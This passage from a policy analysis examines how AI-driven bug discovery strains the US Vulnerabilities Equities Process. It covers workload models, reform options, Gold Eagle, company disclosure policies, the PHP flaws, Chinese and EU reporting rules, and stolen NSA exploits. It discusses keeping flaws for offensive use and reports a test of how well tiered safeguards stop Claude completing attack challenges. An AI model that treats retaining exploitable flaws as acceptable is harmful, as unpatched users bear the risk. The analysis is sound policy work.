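| Assessment and submission (hours) | 800 | 80,000 | 640,000 |
| Consultation (hours) | 1,250 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reports to makers (hours) | 180 | 18,000 | 144,000 |
| Flaws held in the long run | 35 | 3,450 | 27,600 |
| Yearly re-review (hours) | 345 | 34,500 | 276,000 |
| Full-time staff, at 1,600 hours a year | 2 | 161 | 1,288 |
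| Board time (hours a year) | 5 | 538 | 4,300 |

The first column roughly matches what outsiders know of the old process. Its 45 disclosures are close to the 39 made in fiscal year 2023, and its 35 retained flaws fit Healey's estimate of dozens. Healey based that estimate on interviews, public documents and budget information, and most of the audience at the talk where he presented it had guessed hundreds (Fortune, 2016).

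Anthropic's scanning alone had produced 37,966 reported candidates by November, slightly fewer than the number of flaws in the last column. The government could hire 1,288 people if it had to, but the board could not meet for 4,300 hours a year, since meeting eight hours every working day would provide only about 2,000. Even 5,000 flaws would require senior officials from ten departments to meet for about 45 hours a month.

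In each column, the board spends more than half of its time on flaws it has already decided to keep. Consultation is the largest item for staff, which limits how much better tools for technical assessment could save. If models did all the assessment for free, the total would fall by 31 percent. To save more, agencies would have to stop reading every submission.

At 500 flaws a year, the process would need 16 staff and four or five hours of board time a month. A determined government could manage that, so these figures don't show that the process has already failed.

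### Calls for a new process

Healey and Daniel argued in September 2026 for moving beyond the VEP. They expect AI to find so many flaws that the United States will have to change how it retains them for offensive operations. Daniel helped run the process from the White House and published its nine questions in 2014, so he is well placed to judge what it can handle. Their argument is about volume, whereas older complaints were about secrecy and the NSA's central role. The workload estimate supports them if agencies submit thousands of flaws a year. If agencies search narrowly and submit a few hundred, more staff and longer meetings might be enough.

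The equities question came up within days after Mythos Preview was announced. Former NSA official Morgan Adamski warned of a coming debate over whether to disclose the flaws such models find or keep them for offensive use, according to *IC Agencies Briefed on Anthropic AI Model* (2026), a summary that credits Defense One and Nextgov/FCW.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, puts more emphasis on repair in an article whose abstract Schneier (2026) gives in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She examines the growing tension between offensive and defensive equities, and AI-enabled discovery in the United States and China. She recommends faster remediation, large-scale coordinated patching, and sustained investment in automated repair. These measures would help whatever happened to the VEP, since disclosing a flaw protects users only once it is fixed.

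The security company Rapid7 presented a policy paper at a White House consultation in June. Its summary, *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), lists several requests, including an update to the VEP and more investment in the public vulnerability databases. It gives more space to how defenders decide what to patch first. For example, Rapid7 wants vulnerability records to show whether a flaw could be chained with others, which would also help a VEP board. The company sells vulnerability management, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

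Any new policy would have to come from the White House. On 26 November, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that the administration was reorganising its operational and policy structure for cyber after a leadership shake-up.

### Four repairs applied to one batch

Suppose an agency's model finds 1,000 real flaws, and a board with unlimited time would judge 20 of them worth keeping. Under the assumptions above, each flaw takes 41 hours of work before the board meets. The table compares the present process with four possible changes. The figures are again invented, and the review hours exclude reports to makers and later re-reviews.

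| Rule | Flaws that get a full review | Review hours | Valuable flaws lost, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present process | 1,000 | 41,000 | None, if the reviews finish in time |
| Disclosure by default, with at most ten exceptions | 30 that agencies nominate | 1,230 | At least 10 |
| Rules by class of product | 100 in products that few people at home use | 4,100 | 10, if half are in common products |
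| Automated scoring, with human review of the top 50 | 50 | 2,050 | 4, if the score picks out 16 |
| Expiry after six months | 1,000 | 41,000 | None at first, then any the board does not renew |

Capping the exceptions saves the most work, because an agency that wants to keep a flaw must do its own screening and persuade the others that the flaw deserves one of the ten exceptions. But the government gives up at least ten flaws that a full review would have kept. That loss is fairly small when a model can replace a flaw for $20,000 within a month, and much larger when the flaw took years to find. A cap also gives agencies a reason to use all ten exceptions, even if only three flaws deserve one. The cap should apply to the total that the government holds, since ten exceptions per batch would mean a thousand after a hundred batches.

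Rules by class of product would be quicker to apply than case-by-case review and easier for outsiders to check. The government could promise always to disclose flaws in phones, browsers and hospital equipment, and review only those in products that few Americans use. Shared code complicates such rules. The same image library might be inside both a messaging app and a controller in a hostile state's weapons plant, and a rule based on the library's most common use would require the government to disclose a flaw it could have used against the plant. If the list of protected products were published, hostile governments could also switch to products the United States had promised to help repair.

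An automated score based on severity alone would be a poor guide, because a more severe flaw, such as one that gives complete control of a phone, is both more useful to an agency and more dangerous to the public. A score for the board would have to estimate the value of access and the expected harm separately. The agency can easily automate one part of this by rerunning its model to estimate how soon a rival will find the same flaw.

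Existing severity scores are a reason for caution. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public record of known flaws, includes a severity score for each. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, reports a finding by the Commerce Department's inspector general that the NVD's scores matched those of independent assessors only 12 percent of the time. Officials could check an automated score by reviewing a random sample of the flaws it ranked low. If they studied 50 of the remaining 950 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, or 57 flaws.

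Expiry dates don't reduce the work of the first review, but they reduce the number of retained flaws that officials have to keep re-examining. At 5,000 flaws a year, if each retained flaw expired after six months, the government would hold about 250 at a time, compared with 3,450 in the estimate. Expiry dates also suit an advantage that lasts only until rivals get a similar model. The main danger is that renewal becomes routine. The board could guard against this by requiring fresh evidence that nobody else has found the flaw, not just a statement that it is still useful.

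For a government with a capable model, a low cap on the number of flaws it holds, combined with expiry dates, seems the best of these options. It requires the least review, and the government could easily replace the flaws it gives up. But it would send 990 of the 1,000 flaws to software makers at once.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse the administration launched on 14 July 2026, is meant to handle thousands of vulnerability reports. President Trump had ordered its creation on 2 June in Executive Order 14409. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), the order gave the job to the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War and the Secretary of Homeland Security.

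The order asks the clearinghouse to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, and decide which patches matter most. Reports go into VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform, where anyone could submit a flaw at the launch, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In August, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Treasury added software to sort the reports. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE. Analysts at Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the software's maker. Gold Eagle is also meant to send confirmed information to federal agencies and to companies that run critical infrastructure.

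No published rule seems to stop an offensive agency from using a flaw that reaches Gold Eagle before the software's maker knows of it. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists the NSA's director and the Secretary of Defense among the officials who make up the clearinghouse. *Policy Pulse* complained in June that the order specified no disclosure pathway for the flaws that models find. VINCE has since supplied a route for reports to reach the makers, but that route does not limit who may use the reports along the way.

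The strongest legal barrier may be the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from liability when they share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and it lets federal agencies use that information only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems. Collecting foreign intelligence is not on the list. The protection applies only if a report qualifies under the Act and the Act stays in force. In February, Congress extended it only to the end of September 2026, and the administration asked for another ten years. A company could also insist on a contract that bars offensive use. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, suggests using contracts to cover liability and confidentiality if the Act's protections prove insufficient.

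The simplest safeguard would be to tell the maker about the flaw at the same time as the government. This would start the repair immediately and make the flaw ineligible for retention under the charter, though an agency could still exploit it before a patch arrived.

There is little evidence so far on whether Gold Eagle works, and no figures for flaws received, passed on or fixed seem to be public. The White House said at the launch that the programme was already receiving and prioritising reports, but it named no participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would take part. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found its value still unclear. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security warned that "nobody will ever know if this helped" unless the government records a baseline now.

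Moussouris thinks that checking reports and removing duplicates would be valuable, but doubts that the Coordination Center has money for enough analysts. Gold Eagle also has no obvious new funding. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* quotes the White House as saying that the programme would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". The clearinghouse cannot stop outside researchers from scanning whatever they like. Moussouris considers it more realistic for government agencies to coordinate their own scanning. That would help the VEP too, because two agencies that find the same flaw could make one submission.

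Some critics oppose a government clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well, and that any government role should return to a restaffed CISA. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues for decentralised disclosure, with Project Glasswing as a model. It warns that a state-run system would encourage groupthink and give officials more access to companies' algorithms and model weights. Industry has set up several coordination projects, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. These can pass flaws to vendors without giving an intelligence agency early access. But the people running them know less than the government about which flaws foreign spies are exploiting, so the best argument for Gold Eagle is probably that it can help decide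 what to patch first.

A clearinghouse also accumulates secret flaws, even if nobody plans to exploit them. If it receives 5,000 a year and each takes 90 days to fix, it will hold about 1,230 unpatched flaws at any time. Moussouris calls such a database a "bug jackpot" for attackers, and FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026) urges strict access controls and continuous monitoring from the start. In a recent example of the danger, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, disclosed on 24 November that there had been unauthorised access to some of its systems, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). Nobody has reported a connection with Gold Eagle, whose reports go through Carnegie Mellon's platform.

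### How many disclosures the other side can absorb

Publicly disclosed flaws normally get an entry in the CVE catalogue. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), which covers a report by the security company Synack, says that 48,244 CVE entries were published in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024. In the largest version of the workload estimate, the US government alone would disclose 36,000 flaws a year, about three quarters of the 2025 total.

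The people who run CVE disagree about whether it can cope. In August, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, clearly more than a year earlier. A batch of 990 would be at least two and a half times that load. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said that CVE "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, who sits on CVE's board and leads product security response at Intel, doubted that it could keep up. Issuing CVE numbers is probably the easier part, because more than 530 organisations can already do it, and CVE has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary permission. GitHub, one of those organisations, had published over 7,000 entries in 2026 by early August.

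Analysing the entries is a worse bottleneck. According to *Policy Pulse*, the backlog at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) grew from about 13,000 entries to more than 27,000, and the inspector general projected 60,000 during 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the NVD, said in April that it could no longer keep up and would concentrate on the riskiest flaws. In August it asked for ideas on modernising the database. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

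Makers then have to write the patches. Schwartz told the June panel about a Glasswing member, which he did not name, that had needed about 50 urgent patches two years earlier. With Mythos Preview, it was finding 40 such flaws a day, roughly 300 times the earlier rate, and it had fewer staff. Volunteer maintainers have even less capacity, and some have asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

A patch also has to reach the people who run the software. Schwartz described an infrastructure company that normally received two or three patches at a time from one supplier and now faced 50, of which it could test only three. If that happened every week, the company's backlog from that supplier alone would exceed 2,400 after a year. Liz Chernow of Comcast told the same panel that companies can't skip the tests because a patch that fixes one system may take down another.

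Repairs are getting faster in some places. Synack, which sells security testing, reported that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, though its customers are probably quicker than most. CISA has also told federal agencies to fix the most critical exploited flaws in as little as three days. But Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

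These limits give agencies a new argument for secrecy. If a maintainer can't fix a flaw for six months, reporting it now adds one more person who might leak it and protects nobody in the meantime. This argument has some merit, and it would make sense to report the most dangerous flaws first and the rest as maintainers have time for them. Sending a tested patch with each report would shorten the wait, although Schwartz had heard that using AI to repair code cost more than using it to find flaws.

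An agency should not be free to use the flaws in that queue. If makers can accept 20 reports a week, sending all 990 would take about 50 weeks, and an average of nearly 500 would be waiting during that time. If the agency could exploit the waiting flaws, a policy that allowed ten exceptions would give it a working stockpile of hundreds, and the agency would benefit whenever the makers fell further behind. A rule for disclosing flaws in bulk therefore has to either forbid their use before disclosure or count every waiting flaw towards the cap on exceptions.

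## Who decides when a company's model finds the flaw

The VEP charter binds federal agencies, not companies. If Anthropic's model finds the image flaw first, no general American law seems to require Anthropic to tell the volunteers, the government or anybody else. The rules depend on who was running the model. A developer follows its own published policy, a customer follows its contract, and a federal agency has to follow the charter.

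### The developer runs the model

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy for flaws they find in other people's software. Neither policy mentions keeping a flaw to use it. Each company therefore mostly decides when and to whom to disclose, whereas the VEP board must first decide whether to disclose at all. The table compares the VEP charter with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and the terms Anthropic will apply to flaws it reports from January 2027.

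| | VEP charter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Disclose unless an agency shows an overriding interest in using the flaw | Tell the maker as soon as possible | Tell the maker in private, and usually go public only if the maker agrees |
| Criteria | Defence, operations, commerce and foreign relations | Severity, attacks already under way, progress on a fix, and how complex the repair is | Attacks already under way, the maker's response, and harm to OpenAI, its users or the public |
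| Who decides | Ten departments and agencies | Anthropic, generally after a human researcher has confirmed the flaw | OpenAI, after one of its security engineers has reviewed the report |
| Deadline for the maker | None | 30 or 45 days, or seven if attackers are using the flaw | None |
| If the maker doesn't respond | The agency informs the secretariat, and the government may take other steps | Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days, and publishes at the deadline | OpenAI may tell government response teams or the public |
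| Disagreements | Agencies can appeal to the NSC's committees | Anthropic generally accepts the maker's view of severity, but offers no appeal | No appeal |
| Public reporting | A yearly count, published once so far | A running count and a ledger of fingerprints | None promised |

Both companies ask versions of the charter's defensive questions, such as whether attackers already have the flaw and whether the maker will fix it. Neither asks what a spy agency would gain from the flaw or how allies would react. OpenAI does weigh its own interests, since it may publish a flaw when it considers this essential to protect its rights or property. It also checks whether it uses the affected software itself, as any careful company would, but this means it can protect itself weeks before other users know about the problem.

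The VEP lets the Department of Homeland Security object on behalf of hospitals that use the messaging app. No one represents those hospitals when Anthropic gives a software maker more time, and the volunteers cannot ask anyone outside Anthropic to extend a deadline. Six outside firms assess for Anthropic whether a flaw is real and how severe it is, but they do not judge when to publish it.

No outsider enforces the deadlines either. In June 2026, VulnCheck counted ten flaws that Anthropic still had not disclosed after its 90-day deadline. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The extra time may well have protected users, because details of an unpatched flaw help attackers, but maintainers who expect extra time have less reason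 to fix flaws quickly.

Anthropic reports more to the public than the US government does. By 2 November, the dashboard Coopersmith cited in May showed that Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629. The ODNI could not say how many of its 39 flaws the software makers had patched.

The same dashboard suggests that Anthropic holds something like a stockpile. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of them had then gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are flaws that somebody else had already reported. Even if half of the 4,147 are duplicates, Anthropic's backlog is far larger than the dozens of flaws that Healey thought the US government held in 2016. Anthropic attributes the backlog to limited capacity and plans to report the flaws rather than use them, but no outside board reviews them.

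A flaw could also end up back in the VEP under OpenAI's policy, which allows the company to tell CISA or a similar body "in addition to, or instead of" the maker. A flaw reported only to CISA would qualify for review, as would one that Gold Eagle received before the maker did. Anthropic can delay publication for "a compelling security-related reason". Its policy doesn't define the phrase, so a request from an intelligence agency might count.

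### A customer runs the model

Both policies cover only flaws the companies themselves discover. A customer who finds the image flaw with Claude can report it, keep it or try to sell it, within the limits of their contract and the laws against breaking into computers.

Those contracts mostly restrict what customers do with the model. In October 2026, Anthropic combined Project Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security workers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The new programme has three tiers:

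- Defense Access covers investigating incidents and analysing malware and vulnerabilities. Company security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks, but only for organisations, and only on systems that they have permission to test.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank networks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

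Anthropic measured the effect of these limits by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. For a customer outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The test is less informative about finding flaws alone, because Anthropic still lets ordinary customers search source code they own.

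OpenAI divides its Daybreak services in a similar way. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders. Daybreak Red offers specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained partly to find zero-days and build exploit chains.

None of these tiers, as described, sets a deadline for customers to report a flaw in someone else's product. Anthropic might still learn of the flaw because it generally keeps data from the programme to monitor for misuse, though some approved organisations can arrange for it to keep none. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware is not monitored in this way.

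### Project Glasswing as an equities process

In April 2026, ChinaTalk described Project Glasswing as Anthropic's attempt to build "a private-sector vulnerabilities equities process". Anthropic had chosen which organisations could search for flaws with its strongest model before anyone else could use it. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan. By July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws.

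A partner that searched its own product learned of a flaw first and could start repairing it at once. Under the original terms, partners could share findings with Anthropic but not outside the programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. A bank outside the programme might not hear about a flaw in software it used until the patch came out. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew's summary of the report in *The Mythos black box opens*.

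Anthropic relaxed these terms in May, after financial regulators privately pressed for wider sharing. Partners may now share information with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. But Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that sharing is at the partners' discretion, so they may also stay silent. The terms refer to responsible disclosure norms, which typically give makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public. Anthropic's new 30-day deadline covers only the flaws it reports itself.

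In both Glasswing and the VEP, some participants want to keep a flaw secret while other people need a warning. Glasswing's partners have a decent reason for secrecy, because news of an unpatched flaw attracts attackers as well as embarrassing the software's maker. But the companies joined to repair software, so they did not have to decide whether spying through a flaw is worth the danger to everyone else, which is the VEP's hardest question.

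Critics object that 40 to 50 organisations got to use the model for defence before everyone else. Anthropic answers that defenders needed a head start over attackers, who would eventually have similar models. This is a good reason to limit access to the model but a much weaker reason to limit access to its findings, since a bank can use a warning to protect itself without having the model. The May revision partly reflects this point, though a duty to warn affected organisations would go further. The US government now helps vet the members of the top tier, but it has no published role in deciding what they do with the flaws they find.

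### A government agency runs the model

If the NSA finds the image flaw with a model it rents from a company, the charter seems to apply as it would if an employee had found the flaw by hand, because neither of the charter's conditions for review depends on the tool used. Even if Anthropic's staff could see the flaw in their records, it would still not count as publicly known, because Anthropic doesn't make the image library.

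The charter exempts flaws that an agency has agreed not to disclose, so the terms of a contract could matter. In an ordinary licence, an AI company has no reason to forbid customers from telling software makers about flaws. But Glasswing's original terms required partners to keep findings inside the programme, and an agency that accepted them could have argued that the charter exempted everything it found. The Next Web reports that by May the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government while preparing to stop using Anthropic's products. The terms the Pentagon agreed to are not public. An agency could create the same problem by paying a contractor to run the model and deliver finished exploits under a non-disclosure agreement.

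Anthropic's ordinary terms would probably let an agency find the image flaw in its own copy of the library, but not use it on the foreign official's phone, because customers may test only systems they have permission to assess. An agency would need separate terms for spying, and no such terms are public.

Very little is known about how the NSA uses commercial models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov. He did not name the companies involved or the models the agency already uses, or confirm whether it had a model that the public did not. He also promised that people would always check that the models' output complies with the law. The VEP is a policy, not a law, so that promise doesn't clearly cover submitting flaws for review.

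A company may be able to see what the NSA is searching for if the agency uses a model on the company's servers. If the NSA runs the model inside a government-controlled system, perhaps nobody outside the government will know how many flaws the agency has found. Kosiba's remarks don't make clear which arrangement the NSA has.

An executive order from June 2026 could also let the government learn of flaws before defenders do. Under a voluntary arrangement, developers give officials a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The purpose is to test how good the model is at hacking, but a realistic test could easily turn up real flaws in popular software. Officials would then have to submit those flaws to the VEP, unless they intended to report them promptly. A separate directive requires intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly.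 As ExecutiveGov describes them, neither the order nor the directive covers what should happen to the flaws.

The NSA also has its own systems to protect. In November, one of its internal communications systems had an outage linked to patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy help from AI. Mother Jones attributes this account to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. An agency that struggles to install patches has some reason to want fewer surprises, but also some reason to worry about many more disclosures.

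### The PHP flaws

In 2026, OpenAI and its partners handled a discovery of serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, without the VEP. When PHP ran out of memory in the middle of a task, it jumped to its clean-up code, which treated half-built data as complete. An attacker who knew exactly which version of PHP a server was running could exploit this mistake with the right request and run their own code on the server.

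PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). They didn't think it was urgent and couldn't agree on the best fix. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The dates below come mainly from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The date of the first known attack comes from *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, a Hindustan Times opinion article by Goldstein, a security researcher at Vanderbilt University.

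| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July | The security company Calif begins to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the foundation's request. |
| 11 August | A Calif researcher identifies an exploitable flaw, and OpenAI's researchers identify it later that day. |
| August to October | The maintainers write a fix, which requires major changes to PHP's engine, with help from OpenAI and security companies. |
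| 17 October | Amazon sees somebody trying to exploit the flaws. |
| 20 October | Details leak, and the organisers bring the release forward by a day. |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches. The NSA advises organisations that can't patch at once to take their servers offline. |

The flaw fell outside the VEP because the maintainers had known about it since August, although the public didn't learn of it for 71 days. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI and its partners brought in CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Super Intelligence Force before the release, but gives no date. From then until 21 October, the charter did not stop an agency that heard about the flaws from using them, though there is no sign that any did.

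Amazon says it doesn't know how the attackers learned of the flaws, according to Mint's *PHP2Shell vulnerability*. They may have found the flaws themselves, as the Google-owned security company Wiz did independently with AI tools, although accounts differ on whether Wiz found one flaw or both. Someone may also have leaked the information, since the group that knew had grown to include security companies and several governments. Telling more organisations let them prepare but made a leak more likely. Cloudflare, for example, was protecting its customers about nine hours before the announcement, but it saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

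Under the deadline that Anthropic will use from 2027, the details would have come out on 10 September, or on 24 September with the usual extension. That is nearly four weeks before the patch. Anthropic would probably have made an exception, because its policy allows one for unusually complex repairs. OpenAI has no deadline, so it didn't need an exception. This flexibility worked well with maintainers who had asked for the audit, but with a less willing maker it could bring back the open-ended waiting that Project Zero's deadline was meant to end.

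Goldstein calls the case close to the best anyone could hope for. He also writes that within days attackers had broken into systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attacks as of 24 October, so either the break-ins came later or the foundation didn't know about them. Attackers made tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement.

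A patch could directly help only some of PHP's users, because about 73 percent of installations were running versions that the maintainers no longer supported. This makes PHP a hard case on the charter's question of whether enough people will install a patch. But keeping the flaws secret would not have protected those installations for long, since attackers were already at work before the release.

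OpenAI has since proposed a wider framework in which maintainers, AI developers, security companies and government agencies would confirm flaws and prepare defences together. This would make routine what OpenAI did for PHP. It would also give more agencies knowledge of unpatched flaws, and MeriTalk's account of the proposal mentions no rule against using them.

### Encryption weaknesses reported in private

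On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in some current encryption. It urged the operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger standards. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, operators should isolate and monitor any system they can't repair immediately.

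The NSA also issued a calmer statement the same day with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, saying that recent AI advances do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The two statements can both be true if an attack works only against certain systems or needs more computing power than most attackers have, but neither includes enough detail to tell whether that is the case.

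Anthropic had published a theoretical result about encryption two days earlier, but a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. The official declined to name the companies responsible for it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others supported the upgrade in a joint statement, but their support doesn't show which of them, if any, made the discovery.

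The public still doesn't know which encryption method is weak, how expensive an attack would be, or whether anyone has carried one out. The recommended remedy, adopting post-quantum standards, mostly replaces the methods that computers use to agree on keys and check signatures, so the weakness is probably in one of those. Cloudflare's chief executive said "new information" had led the company to move its upgrade deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. This suggests that at least some well-informed engineers take the discovery seriously.

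A weakness in an encryption method also fits the VEP badly. A small group of volunteers can repair the image library, but an encryption method may be part of thousands of products, and no single maker can fix them all. This makes it hard to apply the charter's test of whether "the maker" knows about a flaw. Such a weakness could also have exceptional intelligence value, because agencies can store encrypted messages for years, and a new attack could open old messages that no upgrade can protect.

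The NSA's announcement closely matches one of the VEP board's middle options, which is to give protective advice without describing the flaw. No official has said that the board considered the case. No one has said whether the NSA may use the discovery against foreign systems while everyone else upgrades, who besides the NSA has seen the details, or when the companies will publish them. The warning is good evidence that the government gave some weight to defence, since an agency interested only in reading messages would have kept quiet. But it doesn't rule out the NSA using the weakness against people who upgrade late.

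### Reporting rules in China and the European Union

American companies told the government about the PHP and encryption flaws voluntarily. In China, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must by law report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. This rule is in the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021.

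This duty falls on the maker of the product, not on whoever finds the flaw. A Chinese AI company whose model found the image flaw could report it to the volunteers. The provisions would encourage but not require the company to tell the ministry. They would forbid it from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation other than the maker, so it could not send them to Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse.

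The ministry has nevertheless put pressure on a company that found a flaw in software it hadn't made. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging tool, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well. Chinese AI companies may therefore decide that reporting every flaw they find is safer than relying on the text of the rule.

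The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report a flaw only when they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency and to a national computer security team, which normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. If a company sold a product containing PHP, the failed attempts of 17 October would not have triggered the duty, but a successful attack on the product would have once the company learned of it.

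Critics worry that both laws feed state stockpiles. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the Chinese ministry shares flaws from its database with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. A year earlier, Microsoft had suggested that the rule probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days. In Europe, more than 50 security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that the draft act would give dozens of government agencies access to a live database of unpatched flaws. They asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence or surveillance.

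The worry that spy agencies will stockpile reported flaws is less convincing for Europe. A European maker reports a flaw once it knows an attacker is already using it, so an agency would be stockpiling something that won't stay useful for long. The national team can also delay passing on a report when sharing it would be risky. But the final act doesn't seem to contain the ban the experts wanted, and even a few weeks of access to one official's phone can be valuable.

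In China's defence, a ministry can't protect the country's networks from flaws it doesn't know about, and the same provisions require makers to repair their products promptly. The increase in zero-day attacks after 2021 doesn't prove that the rule caused it, because Chinese hackers may simply have improved. But there is still an opportunity for misuse, because the ministry can learn of a flaw long before a patch exists, even if no attacker has ever used it, and the public can't check who else reads the report.

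Such reports still matter to a state that can find flaws with its own models, because confirming a model's findings takes far more human effort than producing them, and the maker has already done that work. If a Chinese company confirmed 1,000 flaws that a model had found in its products, it would have to report all of them to the ministry within two days, while a European company would have to report only those that attackers had already used.

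## What a thief gains from stolen exploits and from copied weights

A government that wants exploits can steal them from someone else. Since 2016 the NSA, the CIA and an American contractor have all lost hacking tools, and in each case there is some evidence of how the owner found out and how much patching helped. There is no similar history for the weights of a model that is good at hacking, so the comparison must rely partly on tests of open-weight models, which anyone can already copy.

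### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

On 13 August 2016, the Shadow Brokers published NSA exploits for firewalls and offered to auction more tools. Cisco and other firewall makers began fixing their products within days.

The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, came out later. It used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network, and it let an attacker take over another machine without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. The public still doesn't know exactly when or how the agency found out about the theft, and prosecutors do not seem to have charged anyone with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

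Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, and WannaCry, which used it, began to spread on 12 May. WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, another malicious program, NotPetya, used the same exploit among other methods. The White House later put its damage at about $10 billion.

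The NSA's warning gave users a month to patch before criminals could download the exploit, and two months before WannaCry. Most of the computers WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which had a patch available that their owners hadn't installed. People still using Windows XP couldn't get a free patch until after the attack began, because Microsoft had stopped supporting it.

### Vault 7

WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the unit that wrote the tools, had copied them in the spring of 2016. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024 for this and other crimes.

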